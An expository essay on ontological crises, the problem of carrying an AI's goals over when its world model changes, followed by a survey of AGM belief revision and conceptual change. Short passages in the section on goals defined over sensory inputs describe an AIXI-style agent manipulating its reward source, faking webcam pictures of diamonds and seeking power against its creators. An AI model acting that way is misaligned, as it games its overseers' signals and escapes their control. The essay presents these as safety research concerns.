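# How value concepts should be revised when a learner's world model changes

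## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is written in are replaced?

A learner faces an ontological crisis when its goal is not well defined in its new picture of the world. This happens because people and machines state their goals in concepts, and concepts can go out of use. Someone who wants a warm room or a healthy child relies on some account of what the world contains, and a better account may divide the world up differently.

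A few terms make the problem easier to state. A *world model* is the learner's representation of what exists and how it behaves, which the learner uses to predict. Its *ontology* is the stock of entities, kinds and relations that the model uses. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what there is; the computer scientist's sense is narrower, as Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, points out.) A *value concept* is one that appears in the statement of a goal, as "warmth" does in "keep the room warm". A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible state or outcome a number for how desirable it is. On the standard account of choice, the learner scores each action *a* by taking every state *s*, multiplying its probability given *a* by its utility, and adding up:

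EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Theorems such as Savage's, restated in *General agents contain world models* (2025), show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function with respect to some world model. This is a weaker claim than that people carry such tables of numbers in their heads.

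The sum works only if P and U range over the same states. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the founding example of a mismatch. An agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its ontology, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, and the temperature determines the utility. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The new model predicts better, but U is still defined over states described in terms of atoms, while P now ranges over states described in other terms. Physicists have a quantum definition of temperature, so a human reader sees at once what the agent should do. But neither the agent's goal nor its improved physics includes an instruction to adopt that definition.

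Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose world model treats everyday objects as basic. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the utility function no longer gets the kind of inputs it was written for, and the robot's program crashes. A crash is easy to notice. But Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by Stuart Armstrong in which the most dangerous outcome is a new utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find that change hard to detect.

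### New facts, new concepts, new cares

A parent who keeps a nursery at twenty degrees may start behaving differently for different reasons. The parent may learn that the window is open. The old concepts can express this new fact, so P changes while U and the set of states stay the same. Or the parent may come to care more about the fuel bill than about the nursery, in which case U changes over the same states. When the parent's concepts change, the states themselves change, and U no longer has the inputs it was written for, even though the parent has not stopped caring about anything.

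Research on learning offers clear examples of the difference between facts and concepts. Chi (2008), in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*, describes students who believe that the heart reoxygenates blood. A text can correct them by explaining that the lungs do this, without changing what "heart", "lungs" and "blood" mean. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, argues that preschool children who insist that cars are alive have a different concept of life from adults, and that their belief is true given that concept. Rewording will not resolve such a difference because, as Smith explains in the encyclopedia entry *Conceptual Change*, the concepts of a new theory get their meaning largely from one another, and some have no one-to-one counterpart in the old theory.

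This makes it hard to judge from behaviour whether a learner has kept its values. A learner that pursues something new after a conceptual change may still have the same values. Another may keep describing its goal in the old words after those words have come to refer to something else.

### Five kinds of concept change

What happens to a goal depends on how the new states correspond to the old ones. Here, an old state corresponds to a new one if both could describe the same situation. A new state inherits a utility without further decision if at least one old state corresponds to it and all the corresponding old states have the same utility. Otherwise, the old goal gives it either no utility or several conflicting ones. Of the five kinds of change that follow, only refinement regularly meets the condition for inheriting a utility.

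*Refinement* keeps the old concept and describes it in finer parts. For example, learning that water consists of molecules, each with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, doesn't change the goal of keeping a glass of water by the bed. Pärnpuu, drawing on the philosophers Ernest Nagel and Jerry Fodor, attributes the easy cases to bridge laws, statements that tie a predicate of the old theory to a predicate of the new one. Even these cases can leave questions open. *Ontology identification*, a page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, considers a machine whose goal is to make diamonds, which its designers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When the machine learns nuclear physics, the sensible course is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with exactly six protons. But carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon and has two extra neutrons, is now a separate case,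 and the old goal doesn't specify whether it counts.

*Splitting* replaces one concept with two. In Carey's example, the child's concept of family divides into biological family and social family. An adopted child may want to spend the holidays with family. After the split, a holiday with the adoptive parents but without the birth parents corresponds to both "with family" and "without family", so the goal counts as both met and not met. Adding subcategories would not cause this problem, since the general category would remain in use. In a true split, as Smith explains, the later theory treats the original concept as incoherent and gives it no role. For example, children's early idea of weight combines being heavy with being heavy for one's size, which are different kinds of quantity. A goal written in the original concept is well defined only where the successor concepts (the new concepts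 that could take over the old one's role) agree.

In *merging*, one concept comes to cover things that the old theory took to be fundamentally different. Young children understand animals as behaving beings, like people, and plants as something else entirely. Later, on Carey's account, the two coalesce into "living thing". A child who wanted to be gentle with animals and gave no thought to plants can still state that goal, because the new biology still distinguishes animals from plants. But it no longer includes the deep difference that made it seem obvious to limit the goal to animals. If the new ontology had dropped the distinction altogether, the merged concept would have had two conflicting utilities. A goal that already treated the merged things alike carries over without trouble.

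*Moving to another category* keeps a concept's name but changes what sort of thing it names. This matters because people infer a thing's properties from its category. If told that a robin is a bird, they conclude that it lays eggs. Chi separates entities, which can have volume and sit in containers, from processes, which take place over time, and notes that a property of one makes no sense when applied to the other. For example, a baseball game cannot be green. Someone with the everyday belief that ice sends coldness into a drink may want to stop the cold from leaking out of the refrigerator. If cooling is a process, there is no substance called cold to hold in, and the goal as worded corresponds to nothing. The goal "keep the milk from spoiling" is unaffected, which suggests that the goals affected are those that use the properties of the old category.

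*Elimination* leaves a concept with nothing to refer to. Pärnpuu gives the everyday example of a system whose goal is to find somebody's sister, when that person has no sister. Strictly, the concept of a sister survives in this example, and only its object is missing. Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, is a more thorough case, because the theory that replaced it includes no such substance. A goal that rests wholly on such a concept is not well defined, or is so only in the empty sense that every available action serves it equally badly.

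Thinkers can disagree about whether a concept has been refined or eliminated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* recounts such a dispute about the mind. One can hold that common-sense mental notions reduce to brain states, or that they pick out nothing real, but not both. Steven Savitt called the first outcome ontologically conservative theory change and the second ontologically radical. The difference matters a good deal to someone who values the relief of suffering, because their goal refers to something real only in the first case.

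### Goals over sensory inputs alone

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the learner's inputs, since a learner can revise its whole physics and still receive the same kinds of signal through the same senses. The goal of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is defined this way. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides the agent's input in each cycle *k* into an ordinary observation and a numerical reward *r*ₖ, and defines utility as the sum of the rewards to come, *r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ, where *m* is the last cycle. AIXI considers every computable account of how its actions might lead to its inputs, gives simpler accounts more weight, and acts to maximise expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, though *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound on intelligence. AIXI can move from classical to quantum hypotheses without a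 crisis because a reward is the same number under either.

De Blanc grants this but still rejects the approach, because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal "is only a proxy for these external changes". The signal also comes from a system outside the utility function, and the agent may learn to manipulate that system. In the diamond machine example, an AIXI that wanted pictures of diamonds could arrange for something to take over its webcam and show it pictures. The designers can't define AIXI's goal in terms of the diamonds themselves either. Its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict inputs, and according to LessWrong, there is no general rule for finding how many diamonds are in the world that such a program represents.

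Hutter separates out the reward so that humans can tell the agent what is good and what is wrong. But the humans must use their own concepts to decide what deserves a reward. If those concepts change, the trainers face the crisis instead of the agent, a difficulty that talk of proxies can hide.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, widen the design so that the utility function can score whole histories of actions and inputs, without a reward channel. They do this partly because they worry that a reward-maximising AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense. The histories still consist of actions and inputs, so de Blanc's complaint still applies. The goal also has gaps even in this fixed domain, because some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. In one of their examples, a safe action always yields 1,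 while a risky action yields 2 but has an even chance of ending the history, and each later step is worth half the one before. If an ended history yields nothing more, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the probabilities are rescaled so that the history always continues, the risky policy is worth 2 and the ranking flips, so someone has to choose between the two readings.

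*Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal treatment of agents that revise their causal models, takes an approach similar to the sensory one, but milder. It treats utility as a special variable in the model and suggests that it is reasonable to assume the agent can always determine that variable's value, whatever else it observes. This assumption is convenient for studying how causal beliefs change, but it takes for granted that the learner can still tell how well things are going once it describes them in new terms, which is what an ontological crisis calls into question.

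### Never leaving the first ontology

One objection raised in online discussion is that a properly specified agent cannot have an ontological crisis. Such an agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any evidence, and its utility function is defined over the same hypotheses. Evidence shifts probability among these hypotheses but never adds a new one, so the utility function always applies. The agent models everything it sees in its original terms if the hypotheses are rich enough, and grows more and more confused if the world does not fit them.

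This is logically correct, but an example on LessWrong shows the problem with it. The example uses a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms and whose utility function counts the diamonds in them. If this agent runs in the real world and sees the results of quantum experiments, none of its hypotheses can represent quantum fields directly. The simplest one that fits the data is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe that contains the computer. It is hard to predict what it would actually do, but it would behave the same way as an agent that believed in quarks and gave every universe containing them the same utility. The goal is still well defined, but it no longer refers to the diamonds its designers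 wanted.

The objection also applies better to idealised agents than to real ones. A learner with limited computing power thinks of an aeroplane as wings for one purpose and as atoms for another, and it changes its representations whenever it finds more efficient ones. According to LessWrong, the trouble will probably begin with these shifts in representation, long before any new physics.

People seem to follow a version of the fixed-ontology strategy, with some success. Wei Dai suggests that humans keep their everyday ontology of selves, other people and inanimate matter, leave their values attached to it, and use modern physics only where it improves a prediction, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. Dai doubts that this would still work if minds ran as many copies or merged into groups without clear boundaries, since the everyday concept of a person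 would no longer clearly apply.

A learner that does leave its first ontology has to attach its goal to new concepts, and choosing them is partly a value judgement. LessWrong compares the carbon-14 question with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have some of the brain regions and cognitive abilities that people have and lack others, so anyone who redefines "person" in those terms is also deciding whether chimpanzees count, and no further fact about their brains would settle that. Something other than the new world model must therefore guide the choice. It might be the things the old concept picked out, the part they played in the old model, the reasons for wanting them, or the choices the goal recommended in familiar cases. These can favour different new concepts, so the learner needs a rule for deciding which to preserve.

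## How does belief revision theory decide which beliefs to give up?

The problem of what to preserve has a well-studied counterpart in belief revision, the formal study of how a body of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it. Most work in the field starts from the AGM model, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing one provision may mean removing others that jointly imply it.

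Suppose a learner believes that all the guests are vegetarians and that Ann is a guest, and then sees Ann eating a steak. The learner cannot keep both beliefs, but logic alone does not determine which one to give up.

### Three operations and their postulates

AGM represents a learner's beliefs as a set *B* of sentences in a formal language. The set is logically closed, meaning that it contains every sentence that follows from it. In symbols, *B* = Cn(*B*), where Cn(*B*) is the set of logical consequences of *B*. No real learner believes every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interprets *B* as the sentences the learner is committed to believing.

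The model has three operations. *Expansion*, *B* + *p*, adds a sentence *p* and everything that then follows, and removes nothing. *Contraction*, *B* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and as many other beliefs as necessary to keep the rest from implying *p*, and adds nothing. *Revision*, *B* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes as many beliefs as necessary to keep the result consistent.

Expansion has only one possible result. Contraction and revision have many, and AGM narrows them down with postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), which its publishers revised in July 2026, lists six basic ones for contraction:

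| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *B* ÷ *p* = Cn(*B* ÷ *p*) | The result is again a logically closed set. |
| Success | If *p* is not a logical truth, *p* ∉ *B* ÷ *p* | The learner really does give up *p*. |
| Inclusion | *B* ÷ *p* ⊆ *B* | No new beliefs come in. |
| Vacuity | If *p* ∉ *B*, then *B* ÷ *p* = *B* | Giving up what one does not believe changes nothing. |
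| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, *B* ÷ *p* = *B* ÷ *q* | The wording of *p* makes no difference. |
| Recovery | *B* ⊆ (*B* ÷ *p*) + *p* | Adding *p* back restores every original belief. |

Two supplementary postulates concern giving up a conjunction, "*p* and *q*". If the learner would keep a belief when giving up *p* alone and when giving up *q* alone, the learner must also keep it when giving up the conjunction: (*B* ÷ *p*) ∩ (*B* ÷ *q*) ⊆ *B* ÷ (*p* ∧ *q*). If giving up the conjunction removes *p*, it must also remove every belief that giving up *p* alone would remove: if *p* ∉ *B* ÷ (*p* ∧ *q*), then *B* ÷ (*p* ∧ *q*) ⊆ *B* ÷ *p*.

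The basic postulates for revision run parallel. The result is logically closed, contains *p*, goes no further than *B* + *p*, equals *B* + *p* when *p* does not conflict with *B*, is consistent if *p* is, and does not depend on how *p* is worded. Two equations connect the operations, as Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, sets out:

Levi identity: *B* ∗ *p* = (*B* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Harper identity: *B* ÷ *p* = *B* ∩ (*B* ∗ ¬*p*)

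Under the Levi identity, a learner revises its beliefs by first giving up the negation of the new information (contraction) and then adding the information itself (expansion). Under the Harper identity, the beliefs that survive giving up *p* are the old beliefs that the learner would still hold if it came to believe not-*p*. *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2014) emphasises that contraction is the difficult step in a revision, since expansion is mechanical.

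### Largest remainders

Consider a learner with an early theory of heat. Let *c* be "heat is a fluid" and *k* be "a body holds a limited stock of heat". The learner believes *c* and "if *c* then *k*", and therefore *k*. It then watches a metal block give off heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing it, so it accepts not-*k*. To revise its beliefs, it must first contract by *k*, which means giving up enough of them that *k* no longer follows.

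The 1985 paper builds contractions out of *remainders*. A remainder is a part of the belief set that does not imply *k* but would if the learner put back any removed belief. If *c* and *k* are the only atomic sentences in the language, there are two remainders. One keeps *c* but loses "if *c* then *k*", and the other keeps "if *c* then *k*" and its converse but loses *c*. A selection function picks the best remainder or remainders, and the learner keeps the beliefs that all the chosen remainders share. This is called *partial meet contraction*, and an operation satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

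A learner that always picks a single remainder keeps as many beliefs as possible, but after revising it has an opinion about everything. For example, it may have had no view on whether it will snow in Oslo tomorrow. Because it believed *k*, it also believed "*k* or it will snow" and "*k* or it will not snow". Together these imply *k*, and each remainder contains exactly one of them. When the learner adds not-*k*, the one it kept gives it a firm but unfounded belief about whether it will snow.

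The opposite policy is to keep only what all the remainders share. In the heat example, they share only "if *k* then *c*" and its consequences. Not-*k* already implies that conditional, so after the revision the learner believes only not-*k* and its consequences. A sensible contraction lies somewhere between these extremes, but the six postulates do not determine where.

### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors's proposal was to rank beliefs by how much the learner would lose in giving them up. One belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. Write *p* ≤ *q* for "*p* is at most as entrenched as *q*", and *p* < *q* for "*p* is less entrenched than *q*". The ordering has to meet five conditions:

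1. *Transitivity*: if *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *r*, then *p* ≤ *r*.
2. *Dominance*: if *p* entails *q*, then *p* ≤ *q*. The learner cannot give up *q* and still keep *p*.
3. *Conjunctiveness*: *p* ≤ (*p* ∧ *q*) or *q* ≤ (*p* ∧ *q*). Giving up a conjunction means giving up at least one of its parts.
4. *Minimality*: if *B* is consistent, then *p* ∉ *B* exactly when *p* ≤ *q* for every *q*. The sentences at the bottom are the ones the learner does not believe.
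5. *Maximality*: if *q* ≤ *p* for every *q*, then *p* is a logical truth.

The first three conditions together make any two sentences comparable. Dominance and conjunctiveness also give a conjunction the same rank as its lower-ranked part, which the calculation below uses.

Given the ordering, *q* stays in the contraction *B* ÷ *p* if and only if *q* was in *B* and either *p* < (*p* ∨ *q*) or *p* is a logical truth. The rule compares *p* with "*p* or *q*", rather than with *q* alone, because "*p* or *q*" is equivalent to "if not *p*, then *q*". The learner therefore keeps *q* if it is more attached to the claim that *q* holds even without *p* than to *p*.

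In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that every ordering that meets the five conditions gives, by the rule, a contraction that satisfies all eight postulates, and that every such contraction comes from such an ordering. An observer could reconstruct the ordering by seeing which parts of a conjunction the learner gives up, since *p* ≤ *q* if and only if *p* ∉ *B* ÷ (*p* ∧ *q*) or *p* ∧ *q* is a logical truth.

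The theorem resembles Savage's result about choice. A learner that obeys the postulates behaves as if it had an ordering, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one ordering over another.

Adam Grove gave an equivalent account in the same year. He ordered possible worlds, or ways the world might be, by how far they are from what the learner now believes. When the learner accepts *p*, it comes to believe whatever is true in all the nearest worlds where *p* is true.

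### The heat example worked through

Suppose the learner ranks "if *c* then *k*" at 0.8 and "*c* or *k*" at 0.4. Only the order of these numbers matters, so 80 and 4 would work equally well.

The rank of *k* follows from these two. If both sentences are true then *k* is true: where *c* holds, the conditional gives *k*, and where *c* fails, the disjunction does. Conversely, *k* implies each of them. So *k* is equivalent to their conjunction, and a conjunction sits level with its lower part:

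rank(*k*) = min(0.8, 0.4) = 0.4

The rule now settles what happens when the learner contracts by *k*.

- For *c*, the relevant disjunction is "*k* or *c*", which ranks at 0.4. That is no higher than *k*, so the learner gives up *c*.
- For "if *c* then *k*", the relevant disjunction is "*k*, or if *c* then *k*", which is equivalent to the conditional itself. It ranks at 0.8, above *k*, so the learner keeps it.

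The learner then adds not-*k*, following the Levi identity. Not-*k* and "if *c* then *k*" together imply not-*c*, so the learner now denies that heat is a fluid.

Exchanging the two numbers changes the result. With "*c* or *k*" at 0.8 and "if *c* then *k*" at 0.4, *k* still ranks at 0.4, but "*c* or *k*" now ranks above it, so the learner keeps *c* and gives up the conditional. This learner concludes that heat is a fluid and that a body's stock of it has no limit. Both learners began with the same beliefs, received the same information, and obeyed all eight postulates.

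If the two sentences tie at 0.6, *k* also ranks at 0.6, and the learner gives up both sentences and suspends judgement about *c*. Doyle objects that the rule does not let the learner resolve a tie by dropping just one of the two. Lindström and Rabinowicz respond to such cases by making revision a relation instead of a function, so that one piece of news can have several equally reasonable outcomes.

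Of the two ranked sentences, "if *c* then *k*" is equivalent to "if bodies have no limited stock of heat, then heat is not a fluid", and "*c* or *k*" is equivalent to "if bodies have no limited stock of heat, then heat is still a fluid". A learner who ranks one above the other has therefore already taken a view on what not-*k* would mean for the fluid theory. The rule makes the learner act consistently on that view but doesn't supply it.

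### Does the learner change as little as possible?

The usual justification for AGM is the principle of minimal change, that a revision should alter no more than the new information requires. The recovery postulate, the most disputed of the AGM postulates, is supposed to ensure this. Fermé and Hansson report in *Criticism of the Model* (2018) that AGM's three founders thought recovery guaranteed minimal loss.

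The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then reveals that the book is a novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later, a reliable source reports that she had a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, on the basis of a book the reader now knows is fiction.

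The heat learner has the same problem. When it contracts by *k*, it always keeps "if *k* then *c*", however weakly it held that belief, because "*k*, or if *k* then *c*" is a logical truth. Suppose it comes to doubt *k* without accepting the opposite, and later accepts *k* again for a reason that has nothing to do with fluids. It must then believe again that heat is a fluid.

A reviewer of *Recovery recovered*, a paper on the dispute, attributes such cases to AGM's representation of beliefs as a closed set of sentences. Such a set does not record why the learner believed each sentence, and the counterexamples depend on those reasons. One remedy is a *belief base*, a set that lists only the beliefs the learner holds in their own right, from which the rest are derived. If the heat learner's base contains just *c* and "if *c* then *k*", and the learner gives up *c*, only the conditional is left.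 Adding *k* back does not restore *c*.

Attempts to avoid recovery while keeping closed sets have been less successful. A postulate that looks weaker, *core-retainment*, says that the learner may give up *q* only if *q* contributes in some way to its beliefs implying *p*. For closed sets, this implies recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's *severe withdrawal* avoids recovery by keeping *q* only when *p* < *q*. But it implies that, of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without giving up the other. For example, someone who believes that their car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* would be unable to give up at least one of these beliefs without also giving up the other. According to the July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a plausible contraction on belief sets without recovery is "still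 an open issue".

The dispute matters most for a learner that suspends an old belief before it has a replacement. It makes no difference in the heat revision, because not-*k* implies "if *k* then *c*" anyway.

Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that both versions of the minimal change principle are dogmas, and that AGM rests on neither. The first is that a learner should change its previous beliefs as little as possible. The second is that, where there is a choice, it should give up the least entrenched beliefs.

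The AGM postulates for revision permit a learner to discard every old belief whenever new information contradicts any of them, keeping only the new information and its consequences. A chemist who learned that a supposedly pure sample was impure could then also give up unrelated beliefs, such as how to get home. Later researchers added conditions that protect beliefs irrelevant to the new information, and showed that these conditions are compatible with AGM, though AGM does not imply them. *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte, 2001) defines minimal change by Pareto optimality, a standard principle of decision theory, and derives weaker constraints than AGM's, so AGM also imposes some requirements that minimal change, on this definition, does not.

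Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change. *Reason maintenance and belief revision* (1992), also by Doyle, mentions two simple measures, comparing the sets of beliefs that the learner adds and drops or counting those beliefs, and notes that AGM does not adopt a particular measure.

The heat example also casts doubt on the slogan that the least entrenched belief goes first. Suppose the ordering that saved *c*, with "*c* or *k*" at 0.8 and "if *c* then *k*" at 0.4, also puts "if *k* then *c*" at 0.1. Since *c* is equivalent to the conjunction of "*c* or *k*" and "if *k* then *c*", it ranks at only 0.1. Yet the learner keeps *c* and gives up "if *c* then *k*", which ranks at 0.4. The low rank of *c* reflects the possibility that heat is not a fluid but bodies still hold a limited stock of it, which the news has just ruled out. The slogan is true of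 "*c* or *k*" and "if *c* then *k*", whose conjunction is *k*, but a learner that ranked its beliefs one by one and dropped the lowest would wrongly give up *c*.

### What the postulates take for granted

Friedman and Halpern complain in *Belief Revision* that work in the field offers postulates with brief justifications but leaves out the "ontology" behind them. By this they mean the scenario in which beliefs change, specifically what it means for the learner to believe something and what status new information has. They argue that nobody can judge whether a postulate is reasonable without an ontology.

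Friedman and Halpern first argue that the notation *B* ∗ *p* is misleading, because it suggests that the old beliefs and the new information alone determine the result. As the two heat learners show, the result also depends on the ordering, which a set of sentences about heat does not contain. This confusion has led to disputes. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for repeated revision, and Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann showed that one of these postulates contradicts AGM, although Darwiche and Pearl had described a method that satisfied AGM and all their postulates. Friedman and Halpern explain that each side was right, because the contradiction arises only if the thing being revised is a set of beliefs without a ranking.

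They also question two postulates that almost everyone accepts. One is that the learner believes whatever it has just learned. But a scientist who thinks that heavy things fall faster will probably not abandon that theory after a single trial in which a 5-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel, dropped from the tower of Pisa, land together. The postulate holds if "learning" means accepting something as true, but then belief revision theory applies only after the learner has made the hard decision about whether to accept it. In the heat example, the learner made that decision when it took one block of metal to show that not-*k*.

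The other postulate is that learning something one already believes changes nothing. But the information may strengthen the belief. Someone who believes both *p* and *q*, and is surer of *q*, will give up *p* on learning that at least one is false. If that person had first received confirmation of *p*, they might have given up *q* instead.

Friedman and Halpern work out one scenario in full, in which every observation counts as knowledge. The learner can then never observe something and later observe its opposite, so some of the disputed postulates hold trivially, and at least one that others had proposed fails. In a different scenario, the learner weighs each observation against its existing beliefs and may reject it. The AGM postulates suit some kinds of learner better than others, but AGM does not specify which kind it describes.

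### Where an entrenchment ordering comes from

Gärdenfors's guideline is to keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power, so laws of nature generally outrank single facts. This is often sensible, but it does not help the heat learner, who has to choose between two general claims, "heat is a fluid" and a conditional about what being a fluid implies.

Doyle argues that the reason to keep as many beliefs as possible is economic rather than logical. Logic requires only that beliefs be consistent and inferences sound, and a learner that discarded most of its beliefs at every surprise could meet both requirements. On his account, beliefs are worth keeping because they are useful in acting and take effort to acquire. If so, a rational learner should choose the set of beliefs it most prefers after weighing all the advantages and disadvantages, and more beliefs will not always be better. For example,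 Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be safer without some of the true beliefs that the authorities would torture him for holding.

Doyle shows that five of the eight AGM postulates for contraction depend on the learner's preferences among sets of beliefs. If those preferences are unrestricted, the learner's contractions are guaranteed to satisfy only closure, inclusion and success. They can violate vacuity, extensionality, recovery and both supplementary postulates. If the learner always likes a larger consistent set of beliefs at least as well as a smaller one, its contractions satisfy all eight. On this account, minimal change follows from that preference, and a learner without it need not be irrational.

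This creates a problem for anyone who hopes to use entrenchment to decide which goals to carry over. Usefulness in deliberation depends on what the learner wants, and Pollock notes in *Belief Revision* that entrenchment orderings could be taken to reflect personal preferences. An engineer whose plans all treat heat as a fluid to pipe and store has a practical reason to rank *c* highly, but this is no evidence that heat is a fluid. If the engineer then consults the same ranking to settle which goals survive the new physics, the old goals will have helped to secure their own survival. An ordering that is meant to guide the revision of goals therefore needs some support that does not come from those goals. (How preferences themselves should change is a separate matter, to which some researchers have also applied AGM.)

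Real learners also lack a single complete ordering. According to Doyle, they may prefer one belief to another because it is more specific, more recent, longer held, more probable, or from a better authority. These reasons are partial, and they conflict. It is reasonable to believe that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Neither category is more specific than the other, so a preference for specific rules does not settle whether he was a pacifist.

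One might look for a general method that combines such criteria into one ordering. Doyle and Michael Wellman adapted Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to show that no method satisfies five plausible conditions at once when there are more than two options:

- It must work for any set of partial criteria, and its result must be a consistent ranking.
- If some criterion favours *X* over *Y* and none favours *Y* over *X*, the overall ranking must favour *X*.
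- How it ranks *X* and *Y* must depend only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion may always prevail.
- If any criterion compares *X* and *Y*, the overall ranking must compare them too.

Doyle concludes that there is unlikely to be a universal method of rational belief revision. A majority of the criteria can decide between two options, but the heat learner has a third, which is to suspend judgement.

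The result rules out only a method that works for every possible set of criteria. A designer might still show that the criteria a learner actually uses always take some restricted form for which a good method exists. Or the designer might rank the criteria, so that a lower one counts only where all the higher ones give no preference. This produces a usable ordering, but it makes the top criterion a dictator, and Doyle expects such rankings to need continual correction by hand.

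Rankings of individual beliefs can be crude in a similar way. Doyle describes a variant of AGM, by Bernhard Nebel, in which a learner would discard a thousand beliefs if that were the only way to keep one belief that ranks very slightly above each of them.

Even a learner that starts with a good ordering will soon need a new one. Huber gives the example of Sophia, who believes that Tuesday will be rainy, that Wednesday will be sunny and that forecasts are always reliable, and who holds the last belief most firmly. On Monday she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, so she gives up her belief that Wednesday will be sunny. But Tuesday turns out sunny. Either forecasts are not always reliable or she misheard this one, and she has no ordering to decide which belief to give up, because AGM revised her beliefs without providing a new ordering.

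Minimal change can give very bad results when it is also used to update the ordering, although it is the obvious principle to use there. Craig Boutilier proposed a method that changes the ranking of possible worlds as little as it can. Friedman and Halpern test it on an example from Darwiche and Pearl. You see a strange animal and take it for a bird, then look more closely and see that it is red. An expert then tells you that it is a mammal. Under Boutilier's method, you no longer believe that it is red. When you noticed the colour, the method promoted only the worlds in which the animal is a red bird, because that was the smallest change. Worlds in which it is a red mammal still ranked equally with worlds in which it is a mammal of any other colour.

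Darwiche and Pearl's postulates require that when a learner accepts *p*, the worlds in which *p* is true keep their order relative to one another, and so do the worlds in which *p* is false. Many methods meet this requirement, including Boutilier's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that opinions about the proposals still differ widely. All of these methods assume a fixed language, so they reorder possibilities that the learner can already describe and assign no place to those that only a new concept can express.

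## Can the same rules govern a change in the concepts themselves?

AGM uses a fixed language, so it cannot represent a change such as splitting "family" into biological family and social family. No contraction or revision of the learner's old belief set will produce the new belief set, because the old language has no words for the two new concepts.

Strößner (2021), in *Conceptual Learning and Local Incommensurability*, points out that most of formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, assumes a fixed language in the same way. The best-known reason to worry about this comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that the theories on either side of a scientific revolution can be *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common language. In Strößner's formal version, two interpretations of a vocabulary are incommensurable if one of them distinguishes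 some pair of possible objects that the other does not. Sometimes only one of the two makes distinctions that the other lacks. For example, a chemist with separate words for carbon-12 and carbon-14 can describe everything that a chemist with only the word "carbon" can, and can also tell the two isotopes apart. A goal that uses the coarser vocabulary can therefore be restated exactly in the finer one.

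Some researchers have extended minimal change to a growing language. Strößner reports that Huber treats the arrival of new words as a separate step that changes no factual beliefs. Jon Williamson objects that concepts come with beliefs, and he sets three demands in order of priority: the new beliefs should include whatever the new concepts presuppose, otherwise stay as close as possible to the old ones, and be neutral about the rest. A child who learns the word "marsupial" might also learn that some mammals carry their young in a pouch, keep all its old beliefs about kangaroos, and take no view on whether marsupials are cleverer than other mammals. This child only gains a word, but many conceptual changes also rearrange the learner's existing concepts.

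### Thagard's challenge

The philosopher Paul Thagard described a conceptual system as a network whose nodes are concepts and objects. Kind-links connect a concept to a broader one ("a canary is a kind of bird"), part-links connect a part to a whole ("a beak is part of a bird"), rule-links express generalisations ("canaries are yellow"), and instance-links connect an object to a concept ("Tweety is a canary"). In 1992 Thagard ordered the changes such a network can undergo from the least to the most radical. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard’s Challenge*, give the list with these examples:

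1. Adding an instance: "that blob in the distance is a whale".
2. Adding a rule: "whales eat sardines".
3. Adding a part: "whales have spleens".
4. Adding a kind: "a dolphin is a kind of whale".
5. Adding a concept: "narwhal".
6. Collapsing kinds, which means giving up an earlier distinction, as Darwin did with the one between species and varieties.
7. Reorganising the hierarchy, as Darwin did by moving human beings to the branch that holds the other mammals.
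8. Switching trees, which means changing the principle by which the whole hierarchy classifies things. Darwin replaced likeness of form with common descent.

(Thagard counts nine, because he separates weak rules from strong ones.)

Thagard claimed that belief revision can model only the first two changes. Adding an instance or a rule adds one piece of information and leaves the hierarchies of kinds and parts unchanged, whereas the other changes can disturb many links at once. For example, once humans are classified as mammals, every generalisation about mammals applies to them. The distinction is less sharp than the list suggests, since adding a part ("whales have spleens") looks no harder than adding a rule ("whales eat sardines").

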